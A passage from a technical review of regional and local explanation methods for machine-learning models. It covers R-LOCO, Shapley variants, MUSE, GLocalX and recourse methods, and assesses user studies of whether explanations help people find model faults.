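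R-LOCO has an advantage when nobody can query the model, because it needs only a fixed set of inputs and predictions. It is also fast once trained. After 34 seconds of training on the California house-price data, it explained the test instances in 0.03 seconds, while SHAP took 21 seconds and LIME took 35.

### Masking features in real data

In real data, nobody knows which features are active. Amoukou and Brunel therefore trained boosted trees on data about diabetes and California house prices, set the features with the highest scores to zero and measured how much the predictions worsened. If an explanation is good, setting its top features to zero should increase the error a lot, and setting its bottom features to zero should increase it only a little.

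On the diabetes data, R-LOCO performed best, followed by FD-Trees. On the house-price data, R-LOCO was best at choosing the three most important features, but FD-Trees were slightly better when the test removed more features. R-LOCO was also better at finding unimportant features. Clustering SHAP values and averaging them within clusters did not improve on ordinary SHAP for the diabetes data.

These results are more relevant to practice than those on artificial functions, but the test favours R-LOCO because it measures the increase in prediction error, as R-LOCO's scores do. SHAP explains the prediction itself, whether or not it is correct. Setting features to zero can also create impossible inputs, such as a Californian house on the equator if latitude has not been rescaled.

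### What should a Shapley value show?

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they are used to answer a different question. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) treat them as explanations of why a prediction differs from the predictions for a chosen group of reference inputs, so the question changes with the group.

In their example, a model recommends applicants for a removals job only if they are male and good at lifting. Among the applicants, 90% are male and 50% are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, a comparison with typical applicants attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. A comparison with a group in which all combinations are equally common attributes 0.375 to each. Both attributions are correct, but the first mainly shows what sets him apart from other applicants, and the second shows that the model requires both features. *Rational Shapley Values*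 (2021) similarly describes each choice of reference distribution as "the right answer to a different question".

Seen this way, the score for *X*₃ in the six-feature example is a valid comparison of the instance with a population in which half the members depend on *X*₃. But people often read the scores as describing the instance alone. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose authors concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) advises against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

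Another option is to compute Shapley values with a reference group from the instance's own region, as CohEx does. If the group contains only records with negative *X*₆, the Shapley values in the example become exactly *x*₁ for *X*₁, *x*₂ for *X*₂ and zero for *X*₃. Unlike R-LOCO's scores, these values are specific to the instance and have a sign. The analyst must know the region first, and could use a splitting method to find it.

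Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which avoids the need for a region by giving nearby reference inputs more weight. They test it on a function that switches formulas at *X*₁ = 0. Ordinary SHAP and LIME give *X*₁ the same importance at any distance from this border, while Neighbourhood SHAP gives it less as the instance moves away. The user has to choose the width of the neighbourhood, as in LIME, and all scores shrink to zero as it narrows. But trying several widths requires no further queries to the model, so they recommend plotting the scores across a range of widths.

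In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) replace absent features with small random changes around the instance and measure how much each feature reduces the variance of the output. In one test, they changed the outcome formula for one group of simulated patients and then explained the prediction for a patient in another group, where the formula stayed the same. SHAP's score for the second feature went from positive to negative, while the scores from VARSHAP and LIME remained fairly stable. Across three real datasets and nine quality measures, VARSHAP had a slightly better average rank than SHAP, but SHAP usually ranked higher on the measures of faithfulness to the model.

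Amoukou and Brunel compare R-LOCO with ordinary SHAP and LIME, but not with these local versions. Their experiments are therefore stronger evidence against SHAP's usual reference group than for regions as the solution.

### Refitting describes the data

Unlike permutation importance, R-LOCO trains new models, so its scores may describe the data more than the black box. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi, 2024) presents refitting as an advantage for researchers who want to learn which variables produce the outcome. Refitting is a drawback, however, for explaining one model's prediction.

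They give the example of a bank whose model refuses a loan because of the applicant's credit score, although low income is the true reason she might not repay. Suppose the model uses only the credit score, and income predicts that score almost perfectly. A model refitted without the credit score can use income instead and make nearly the same predictions. R-LOCO would then give the credit score almost no importance, even though it alone determined the refusal. Using the black box's predictions as the target does not solve this problem.

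For a linear model with slope β, Verdinelli and Wasserman show that the LOCO score of feature *j* is

$$\beta_j^2\;\mathbb E\Big[\big(X_j-\mathbb E[X_j\mid X_{-j}]\big)^2\Big].$$

The second factor is the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. If a normally distributed feature has a correlation of 0.95 with another, its score falls to about 10% of what it would be if the features were independent. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest dividing the score by this factor, which restores β² in linear models but does not fully remove the effect of correlation in other models.

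The problem doesn't arise in the controlled tests because their features are independent, so a perfect refitted model gives the same result as averaging the black box's predictions over the missing feature's values. An analyst who can query the black box could calculate these averages directly, as Laberge and colleagues do for permutation importance, and then cluster the results without training new models. With correlated features, this would preserve the credit score's importance, but some of the inputs would be unrealistic.

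### Regimes that differ only in sign

Amoukou and Brunel also report a function on which R-LOCO fails. It equals *X*₂ if *X*₁ is positive or zero and −*X*₂ otherwise. When either feature is removed, the best prediction is zero, so both features score *X*₂² on both sides of *X*₁ = 0. Because squaring removes the sign, R-LOCO fails to distinguish the two regimes.

The three-feature example from earlier sections poses the same problem. At *X*₁ = 0.5, the output is 1.6 for an instance with *X*₃ = 0.1 and −1.6 for one with *X*₃ = −0.1. Their R-LOCO vectors are identical, although the slope for *X*₁ is +3 at the first and −3 at the second. R-LOCO would correctly show that *X*₁ and *X*₃ matter but would not show the border where the effect of *X*₁ reverses.

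As a remedy, Amoukou and Brunel propose adding the signed differences between the predictions with and without each feature. In their two-feature function, both differences equal the output *f*, so the extended vector is (*f*², *f*², *f*, *f*). This vector does not separate the regimes, although they state that it does. The instances *X*₁ = 0.3, *X*₂ = 0.5 and *X*₁ = −0.3, *X*₂ = −0.5 belong to different regimes, but both have an output of 0.5 and therefore the same extended vector. Clustering the ICE curves for *X*₂ by slope, as VINE does, would separate them, because the slopes are +1 and −1.

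## How many regions should an explanation have?

Every method described so far leaves the number of regions partly to the user, who sets the number of clusters, the tree depth or, in GADGET, the smallest improvement that justifies another split. Each further region can raise fidelity, but it gives the reader another rule or curve to learn and leaves fewer records in each region. Some researchers express this trade-off as a single score and use an algorithm to search for the best set of regions.

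### BETA and MUSE

Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017) did this for classifiers in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, with a method called BETA. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) developed it into MUSE in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*. Both methods use two levels of if-then rules. An outer condition *q* describes a region, such as "exercises and does not smoke", and each inner rule assigns the class *c* to people in that region who meet a condition *s*.

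For a set *R* of such rules, the algorithm computes five quantities:

- **Disagreement:** how many records satisfy a rule but get a different class from the black box.
- **Overlap:** how many records satisfy two rules at once, added up over all pairs of rules.
- **Coverage:** how many records satisfy at least one rule.
- **Length:** the total number of conditions.
- **Shared features:** how many features appear both in a region's description and in its inner rules.

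It then looks for the set that maximises

$$\lambda_1(P-\text{length})+\lambda_2(O-\text{shared})+\lambda_3(O'-\text{overlap})+\lambda_4\,\text{coverage}+\lambda_5(F-\text{disagreement}).$$

The weights λ set the importance of each term, and the constants *P*, *O*, *O′* and *F* are large enough to keep every term non-negative. The user also caps the number of rules, the number of conditions in any *q* or *s*, and the number of regions. In MUSE's experiments these caps were 20, 7 and 5, so the search chose the regions, up to a limit of five that people had set.

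Finding the best set is NP-hard, so Lakkaraju and colleagues use a local search that always reaches at least about a fifth of the highest possible score. The constants make this guarantee weaker than it sounds. An explanation with no rules scores zero for coverage but the maximum on the other four terms. With equal weights, *F* alone is at least as large as the most that coverage could add, so the empty explanation always reaches at least half of the highest possible score.

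The evidence for the method therefore has to come from experiments. The main test used a five-layer neural network that predicts depression from the records of about 33,000 people. With five regions, BETA's predictions matched the network's for about 85% of people, while LIME needed about 20 local models to reach the same level of agreement. BETA's rules covered 95% to 98% of people, with little overlap.

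MUSE's rules were fairly long, needing an average of ten conditions each to reach a fidelity of about 80%. Rule sets and rule lists without an outer level needed at least 20.

MUSE also gained from choosing the regions and the inner rules together. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared it with a procedure that fixes the regions first, then fits a separate rule set or rule list in each. At the same fidelity, MUSE used 22% fewer rules than the rule sets and 38% fewer than the rule lists.

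### The MUSE user study

Both papers report the same study, in which 33 people each saw one type of explanation of the depression network and answered five questions. One question was whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be classed as healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions with regions tailored to each question. For a question about smoking and exercise, for example, those two features defined the regions.

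| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Rule set without regions | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Rule list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| MUSE, tailored to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

If the 33 participants were evenly divided, each of the first three rows represents 55 answers, and MUSE's lead over the plain rule set is about three answers. The differences in time are more striking. But the researchers marked the answers against the explanation rather than the network, so the study shows only that people can read the rules quickly and correctly. They may still have misunderstood the network, which the rules may contradict in 15% to 20% of cases. The tailored version also assumes that users know which features to ask about.

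The choice of features can be abused too. *How do I fool you?* (2019) extends MUSE to prefer features that users consider relevant and leave out those they would object to, such as race. Because features are correlated, such an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still hide what the model relies on.

### Merging local rules with GLocalX

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) work in the opposite direction in *GLocalX*. They start with one local rule for every record and merge the rules step by step:

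1. Find the two sets of rules that cover the most similar records. Similarity is the number of records that both sets cover, divided by the number that at least one covers.
2. If two rules predict the same class, join them by widening the ranges of shared features and dropping any condition that only one rule has. "Over 50 and an office clerk: refuse" and "over 40: refuse" become "over 40: refuse".
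3. If two rules conflict, keep the more faithful one and trim the other.
4. Accept the merged set if it passes the test below. Otherwise, try the next most similar pair, and stop when no pair passes.
5. Discard the least faithful of the remaining rules.

The test uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to balance a model's fit against its complexity. GLocalX accepts a merger of *E*₁ and *E*₂ if

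$$\mathrm{BIC}(E_{\text{merged}})\le \mathrm{BIC}(E_1\cup E_2),\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln \hat L .$$

Normally, *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of records and ln *L̂* the log-likelihood. Setzu and colleagues replace *k* with the average rule length and the log-likelihood with fidelity. The criterion therefore penalises long rules but not a large number of rules. The filter in the last step largely determines how many rules the reader sees.

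Trimming can also remove too much, because it treats each feature separately. In an example from the paper, one rule accepts managers over 20 who ask for more than 8,000, and a more faithful rule refuses unemployed people over 25 who ask for at least 10,000. These rules never conflict, because nobody is both a manager and unemployed. Trimming still narrows the first rule to managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for 8,000 to 10,000, leaving no rule for a 40-year-old manager.

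The table shows fidelity on held-out records for four strengths of the final filter, with the number of remaining rules in brackets.

| Data and model | Weakest filter | | | Strongest filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, neural network | 87.2% (53) | 90.5% (17) | 91.1% (10) | 90.9% (3) |
| Income, support vector machine | 85.9% (56) | 86.8% (22) | 90.2% (10) | 86.5% (3) |
| Reoffending, neural network | 76.9% (16) | 75.1% (8) | 75.7% (5) | 75.9% (4) |
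| Tax fraud, random forest | 85.5% (48) | 87.3% (16) | 80.6% (9) | 81.4% (3) |

More rules often made the explanation worse. The earlier result that splitting never lowers the best attainable fidelity does not apply here, because it assumes separate regions and GLocalX's rules overlap. When several rules cover a record, GLocalX uses the one with the highest measured accuracy. It merges rules using batches of 128 records, so a poor rule that happened to do well on one batch can override a better one.

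Keeping all the local rules is even worse. For the reoffending network, the 1,515 original rules together had a fidelity of 62.7%, compared with 75.9% for three merged rules. Ordinary surrogates were sometimes more faithful than GLocalX but much larger. For a random forest trained on the income data, GLocalX reached 90.2% fidelity with 10 rules, while a small decision tree reached 93.5% with 26 and a full tree reached 95.9% with 926.

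These figures lack a baseline. GLocalX assigns the majority class to any record that no rule covers, but Setzu and colleagues do not report how faithful it would be to assign that class to every record. The number of rules can also overstate the number of regions. In their example with six rules for reoffending, three cover only records that another rule with the same outcome already covers.

In *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues build a tree of explanations from any local method rather than settling on one number of regions. The tree has intermediate levels between single instances and the whole dataset.

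### How many records does a region need?

A good overall fidelity can hide a bad region, so each region needs its own figure. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, define the fidelity of a surrogate tree separately for each leaf, as the estimated probability that the black box predicts the leaf's class. For a region with true fidelity *p* and *n* held-out records, the standard error of this estimate is

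$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The table shows the consequences if an analyst accepts only regions with a measured fidelity of at least 90%.

| Records in the region | 95% margin of error at a true fidelity of 90% | Chance of accepting a region with a true fidelity of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±13 points | 40% |
| 50 | ±8 points | 22% |
| 140 | ±5 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | ±2 points | Almost zero |

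An analyst who wants a margin of five points therefore needs about 140 held-out records per region, or 1,400 for ten regions of equal size. The records must be held out because a search over many candidate regions will favour those that look good by chance.

Published experiments do not always meet this standard. MUSE considers only conditions that hold for at least 1% of records. In the depression data that is 330 people, but MUSE's validation set is 5% of the data and would contain only about 17 of them. The GLocalX experiments used 89 test records from the German credit data, on which a small decision tree beat GLocalX by 79.6% to 78.6%, a difference of one applicant.

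Anyone who can query the black box can also generate more records for a small region. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) gives a theoretical reason to expect surrogate trees to become more stable as the sample grows. When Setzu and colleagues replaced GLocalX's data with artificial records of similar distribution, fidelity fell by at most about three points. But artificial records may be unrealistic, and they can't be used to check whether the model's predictions in a region are correct.

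### Do the borders stay in place?

Even when every region is large enough, a new sample or random seed may produce different regions. CALMs kept the same tree structure for most features when retrained, while CohEx's cohorts changed considerably from run to run.

Estimates of where a model works well can be just as unstable. Craig and colleagues considered using the black box to guide their local models only in areas where it improved on a single linear model, but the local comparisons of error varied too much to be reliable. They therefore decide once, for the whole dataset, whether to use the black box as a guide.

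*CFIRE* (2025) tests stability across models. Its method finds sets of features that local explanations often mark as important together and turns them into rules. When applied to 50 accurate black boxes for each task, it produced explanations that performed similarly well for all of them. This is evidence that performance is stable, but the regions' borders may still vary, since equally accurate models can divide the data differently.

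A practical check is to repeat the whole procedure, including the search for regions, on several splits of the data. *GLANCE* (2024), a study of advice for people who receive unfavourable decisions, does this. It flags a result as unstable if the share of people helped has a standard deviation of more than five percentage points across splits, or if the cost of the advice has a standard deviation of more than half its average.

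### Advice for one person, a group or everyone

Such advice is called recourse: it names a change that would reverse the decision. It is a useful test of how many regions to have, because anyone can make the advised change to the input and query the model again. Researchers use four main measures:

- **Size:** the number of rules, actions or groups.
- **Coverage:** the share of affected people who receive any advice.
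- **Effectiveness, or validity:** the share for whom the advised change produces the desired decision.
- **Cost:** how much a person has to change.

An invented example shows how they interact. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose income is too low, and their shortfalls are spread evenly between 0 and 10,000. A single amount that works for everyone must be 10,000. With *k* groups of equal size, each told the largest shortfall in the group, the average cost is

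$$5{,}000\left(1+\frac1k\right),$$

or 7,500 for two groups and 6,250 for four. Individual advice costs 5,000 on average. Telling everyone to earn 5,000 more also costs 5,000, but works for only half of them, so a low cost means little without the effectiveness.

GLOBE-CE avoids most of this loss with a single rule. It gives everyone the same direction of change *d* but their own distance *k*, so the new input is *x′* = *x* + *kd*. In the example, each person is told to earn more by the amount of their own shortfall, and the average cost is 5,000 without any groups. Groups are therefore worthwhile mainly if people need different kinds of change.

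### Rules for groups

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, adapt MUSE's two levels for their method, AReS. The outer condition describes a subgroup, and each inner rule gives a current state and the state to change it to. The objective rewards coverage and penalises advice that fails or is too hard to follow. AReS also caps the number of rules and subgroups.

AReS estimates how hard each feature is to change by asking experts to compare features in pairs. If *p* is the share who find feature *i* harder to change than feature *j*, the costs β satisfy

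$$p=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}} .$$

For example, if 80% say that income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts, income's cost is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4.

*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2024) presents T-CREx, which uses separate rules for where people start and where they should end up. It grows surrogate trees and keeps the largest boxes in which, say, at least 90% of records get the desired outcome. Each box must also contain a minimum share of the data. A box's score is the number of features a person has to change to reach it, minus the box's share of the data, and lower scores are better. Because that share is at most 1, it mainly decides between boxes that require the same number of changes.

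T-CREx then divides the input space into regions, so that the same box is easiest to reach for everyone in a region. In a two-feature example, it reduces 73 candidate boxes to four and sorts people into seven regions. Someone looking for advice only has to find their own region.

### When do groups help?

*Unifying Perspectives* (Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues, 2024) uses one optimisation method for all three scopes, which makes the comparison fairer. The global version moves every input in the same direction but by its own distance, like GLOBE-CE, and the group version uses one direction per group. Cost is the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs. The table shows results for neural networks, with the average number of groups in brackets.

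| Data | Cost with one direction | Cost with groups | Cost with individual advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 0.36 | 0.48 (17) | 0.47 |
| Law school records | 0.38 | 0.36 (4.4) | 0.32 |
| Wine types | 0.73 | 0.81 (1) | 0.69 |
| Artificial clusters | 0.48 | 0.46 (1.6) | 0.39 |
| Artificial half-circles | 0.45 | 0.46 (11) | 0.30 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 16.4 (2.8) | 11.4 |

Individual advice required smaller changes than group advice on all six datasets. Group advice required smaller changes than a single direction on three datasets and larger changes on the other three. Some of these differences are noise, since the group version for wine also used only one direction but its changes were larger by 0.08. The method also tries to make the new inputs realistic, so it does not always find the smallest change.

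Groups improved effectiveness more. On the half-circles, where the border between the two classes curves, a single direction worked for 91% of instances, while using groups worked for all of them. On the other datasets, every version worked for all instances. In the same experiments, GLANCE's effectiveness rose from 68% with one action to 84% with three groups on the half-circles, and from 57% to 84% with two groups on the wine data. On the credit and law data, which have only two classes, it was 97% with one action and 95% with groups.

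More groups can also make the advice more realistic. When Furman and colleagues increased the number of groups from two to ten for a logistic regression on the credit data, the share of advised inputs that were realistic rose from 51% to 65%, while effectiveness stayed at 98% or 99% and cost hardly changed. Realism kept rising by about one point per group after seven groups, although they conclude that the benefits level off at about that number. Their conclusion rests partly on a measure of similarity between the groups' directions that they call cosine similarity, but they report values up to 7.72, and a cosine cannot exceed 1.

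The results for T-CREx show that describing groups with simple rules can require many more of them. On the digits it needed 91 groups on average, with a standard deviation of 51 between runs, compared with 2.8 for the method of Furman and colleagues. However, their method assigns people to groups during the optimisation and gives no rule for membership, so a new applicant could not look up the right advice.

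T-CREx's advice worked for only 79% of people in the law data and 83% of instances in the half-circles. This may be because a box's accuracy is averaged over the records inside it, while a person who makes the smallest sufficient change ends up at its edge. T-CREx's reported costs are also hard to believe. On the artificial clusters its cost was 0.01, while a method that looks for each individual's nearest successful change had a cost of 0.23.

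The results for AReS show why cost and effectiveness should be judged together. In *GLANCE*'s tests, with at most eight actions, a faster version of AReS had low costs on the income data but worked for only 7% to 14% of people. GLANCE's own two methods were close to 100% effective in most cases. In 48% of comparisons, they were at least as good as a rival on both measures and better on one, while the rival had that advantage in 3%. Furman and colleagues found lower figures for GLANCE, but they used different datasets and have a competing method.

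Group advice is most useful to someone who has to judge the model. With AReS, an auditor can define subgroups by race or gender and compare what each would have to change. Furman and colleagues' method divided refused credit applicants into six groups. Some groups mainly needed more accounts in good standing, while others needed to reduce their revolving debt. A single direction for all applicants would hide this difference, and thousands of individual recommendations would make it hard to see. An applicant gains less from grouping, because advice designed for her alone usually takes less effort to follow.

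## Do regional explanations help people find faults and understand models?

The practical case for regional explanations is mostly that they help with debugging. As Britton argued, an engineer cannot debug a model from a handful of local explanations, and reading more helps only slowly. If a fault affects 1% of records, the engineer needs about 300 random explanations for a 95% chance of seeing one affected record, and more than 900 for the same chance of seeing five, which might suggest a pattern.

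A global summary includes the affected records but dilutes them. Wallach and Vaughan (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, warn about the common practice of ranking features by the average size of their local scores over all records. Suppose one feature scores 10 for 1% of records and zero for the rest. Its average is 0.1, the same as for a feature that scores 0.1 everywhere, so the ranking doesn't show that a few predictions depend heavily on the first feature.

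A regional explanation could instead identify the affected group, so that the engineer could check the model's behaviour there against expert knowledge and correct it. Britton gives an example from medicine. A rule-based model of pneumonia risk, trained on hospital records, treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the patients with asthma had done well only because hospitals treated them aggressively. A neural network trained on the same records might have given these patients lower priority without anyone noticing.

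In this case, a doctor could recognise the fault from the words "patients with asthma" alone. But the researchers found the fault in a model they could read, so the example does not show that an algorithm can find such a group in a black box.

### Faults found by clustering heatmaps

The best-documented cases come from image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model. Both were trained on a public set of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses very accurately. The paper explained single predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a model's output to give every pixel a score, shown in a heatmap.

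The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag naming their source. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the classifier gave "horse" a much lower score. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. They call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

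Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the tag in individual heatmaps. This is not surprising, because ten random horse photographs have an 89% chance of including at least one with the tag. The horse example, though the best known, is therefore weak evidence that grouping explanations helps people find faults.

To examine whole datasets, they developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class, clusters the heatmaps by similarity and shows the clusters to a person. For horses, it found four strategies:

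- looking for a horse and rider
- looking for a source tag in upright photographs
- looking for hurdles and other signs of riding
- looking for a source tag in wide photographs

The tag probably appears in two clusters because it is in a different place in upright and wide images, so the reader has to notice that both clusters show the same fault.

The neural network's aeroplane images are better evidence, because grouping the explanations with SpRAy revealed a fault that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, one at a time. SpRAy showed that the network used several very different strategies for aeroplanes, one of which relied on the image borders. The network accepts only square images, so a program had padded the photographs. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected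 the network's output.

SpRAy needs access to the model's internal workings to compute these heatmaps, and the user has to describe each cluster. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) automates part of the inspection by scoring how clearly the clusters separate, so people can look at the most suspicious ones first. But a distinct cluster may be harmless, because it can be valid for a model to recognise some ships by their sails and others by their bows.

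The examples from tabular data are less convincing. The methods' developers themselves found VINE's impossible months and GADGET's uneven effect of ethnicity in an imitation of COMPAS, and they did not test whether someone with another tool would have found the same thing. In one of the credit-scoring examples from Chan and colleagues, an expert replaced the most useful features with random numbers and retrained the network. SUBPLEX then showed two groups of applicants. The network relied on a clean payment record for about a third of them and had no clear basis for scoring the rest. This finding helps show where the network fails, but the expert had damaged the data and already knew that something was wrong.

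### Does finding the group help to repair the model?

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether SpRAy's groups are accurate enough to use in repairs. They used image datasets in which an irrelevant feature nearly always accompanied the right answer. A model trained on them can score well by using that feature, but it fails on the few images that break this pattern.

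Four of the five repair methods that Delzer and Bender compared require a group label for each image. For example, Group DRO trains the model to reduce its error on the group where that error is highest. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, using a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. Delzer and Bender ran these four methods once with the true group labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

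SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and with very small groups. Engineers need the most help with small groups, because these are the hardest to find by chance. Even so, Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative apart from labelling the images by hand. They also found it hard to choose between repaired models, because the validation data contained so few of the exceptional images.

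Counterfactual knowledge distillation improved models more consistently than the other methods, and it needs no group labels. It creates slightly altered images that would change the model's prediction and adds them to the training data. It starts from explanations of single images and never has to describe a group, whereas the debugging argument depends on an engineer finding a group and then fixing the model's errors on it.

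### What people infer from one explanation

An accurate explanation is of little use if people apply it to the wrong cases. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested this with local explanations of a neural network that scores applications for a higher credit limit. They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. After seeing one applicant's ICE curves, all nine assumed that the same trends held for other applicants. They all also thought a curve's steepness or shape showed how important the feature was for the applicant's current score, which an ICE curve does not show.

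Showing three types of explanation side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes. Participants tended to keep to the explanation they found most intuitive and treat the others as confirmation of it.

Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people. Each person saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves for two applicants and later answered ten questions about two new applicants using the same type of explanation. The explanations contained the answers to only four questions, so the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

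Before the test, some participants could also ask a chatbot questions. One version told them when the explanation on the screen could not answer their question, and why. The other did the same and then showed an explanation that could. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that participants recognised as such.

| Help before the test | SHAP scores | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
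| Chatbot that stated the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits and added a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had used the second chatbot also answered about 13 percentage points more of the answerable questions correctly, so they were not simply choosing "cannot tell" more often. The experiment did not include a chatbot that only added suitable explanations, so the only evidence that this would not have been enough comes from the nine interviews.

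These results support one advantage of regional explanations, since readers may be less likely to apply an explanation to other cases if it states which cases it covers. However, only two of the six unanswerable questions were about other applicants, and the percentages combine all six. Most of the others tested for different mistakes, such as judging importance from the slope of a curve, which people could make just as easily with a regional curve. Even with the most help, participants failed to recognise more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

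Local explanations can also make people overestimate what they know. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested for an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a complicated system until they have to explain or use it. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with a random forest's predicted risk of default. Colours showed the SHAP value of each entry, and participants could load more requests or invent their own. They then described how the model worked and answered eight questions about its predictions for other requests.

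The 40 supervised participants answered 2.85 questions correctly on average and the 107 online participants answered 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 on average before they saw any explanations and at 4.75 afterwards. After they learned their test results, the average fell to 3.64, below the initial rating. The final rating was lower than the one given after exploring the explanations for 72% of the online participants and 63% of the supervised ones.

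This fits Britton's claim that a few local explanations are not enough to understand the model. But all participants had seen SHAP values before the test, so the study doesn't show how much the values helped. It also had no group that received global or regional explanations, and such a group might have been just as overconfident.

### Do groups work better than single cases?

Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018), in *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, came closest to testing the debugging argument directly. They gave 100 people two models that classify houses as expensive or cheap. One was 88% accurate but had learned from biased data that larger houses tend to be cheaper. The other made more sense but was 82% accurate. Participants said how much they trusted each model and why.

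A quarter of the participants saw a table of individual houses, and another quarter saw the same kind of table with an explanation for each prediction. The remaining half saw histograms that combined many houses, with or without explanations. The histograms let people compare subsets, such as the houses the model classified correctly and those it misclassified.

People who saw combined explanations were significantly more likely to detect the bias than those who saw individual ones, and Krause and colleagues concluded that individual explanations may have made people worse at the task. However, the plain table without explanations seems to have worked about as well as the histograms. Krause and colleagues note that people could find the bias in every condition, and they expect histograms to have a greater advantage with more data or more complex errors.

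The evidence is also statistically weak. Each condition had only 25 participants, and the significant differences had *p*-values between 0.03 and 0.05, so not all of them would remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The study formed its subsets from the predictions and true outcomes rather than using an algorithm to search for regions where the model behaves differently. It therefore supports combining explanations but does not test whether regions found by an algorithm are more useful than simple groups.

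A quarter of the participants who found the bias still preferred the biased model. One participant reasoned that the data must be "more trustworthy than my common sense".

Chan and colleagues evaluated SUBPLEX in one-hour interviews with five data scientists. When the participants compared groups, they noticed that some features, which the developers had scrambled, had surprisingly high scores in one or two groups. They suggested possible causes, including overfitting, leaked data and a faulty explanation method. They also asked what the positions on SUBPLEX's map meant, and most were sceptical of its layout. Chan and colleagues wanted general impressions rather than a measure of effectiveness, so they did not compare SUBPLEX with another tool or check whether the suggested causes were right.

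*FINCH* (2025), which presents a tool for showing interactions among several features, reports a similar mixture of interest and difficulty. Its participants were experienced in machine learning and quickly understood subsets defined by one feature. Some needed help when the tool added more features, and they found the display of interaction effects hardest to read. This is a concern for regional explanations in general, because interactions are the main reason for dividing the data.

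Other experiments combine the scopes, so their results can't be used to compare one scope with another. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), one group of participants received only accuracy percentages, while another also received a visualisation with both local and global information. The study had 196 participants, more than most of the other studies, but any difference between the groups could come from the local information, the global information or the use of pictures.

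None of these studies gave people global, regional and local explanations of the same model and compared how well people found faults with each. Researchers could test this directly by planting a known fault in a model, giving each participant one type of explanation and the same amount of time, and counting how many describe the fault correctly. They would also need a group that sees only the data and predictions, since the plain table did so well in the house-price study.

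### Searching for errors instead of behaviour

Engineers can also search for faults directly. A slice discovery algorithm looks through labelled data for groups of examples, or slices, that have something recognisable in common and on which a trained model makes unusually many errors. A regional explanation instead describes how the model behaves.

Slice discovery and regional explanation can give very different results. In the horse example, the tag helped the Fisher vector classifier get the right answer, so a search for errors would probably miss the tagged photographs. It might flag the horses without tags, but an engineer would still have to work out what they lacked. A bike-rental model treats working days and other days very differently but may be accurate on both. A search for regions of behaviour returns this split even if there is no error to fix. Slice discovery also needs the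 true outcomes, whereas a regional explanation can be computed without them.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slices lead people to correct conclusions. They trained a neural network to detect objects in everyday photographs and applied two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to five types of object, such as trains and broccoli. Both algorithms cluster the images using information about the model's errors. As a baseline, the researchers used random images in which the model had missed the object.

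Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 sets of 20 images and wrote down where they thought the model did badly, for example on "broccoli on pizza". Johnson and colleagues then looked for other images that fitted each description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

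| Images shown | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

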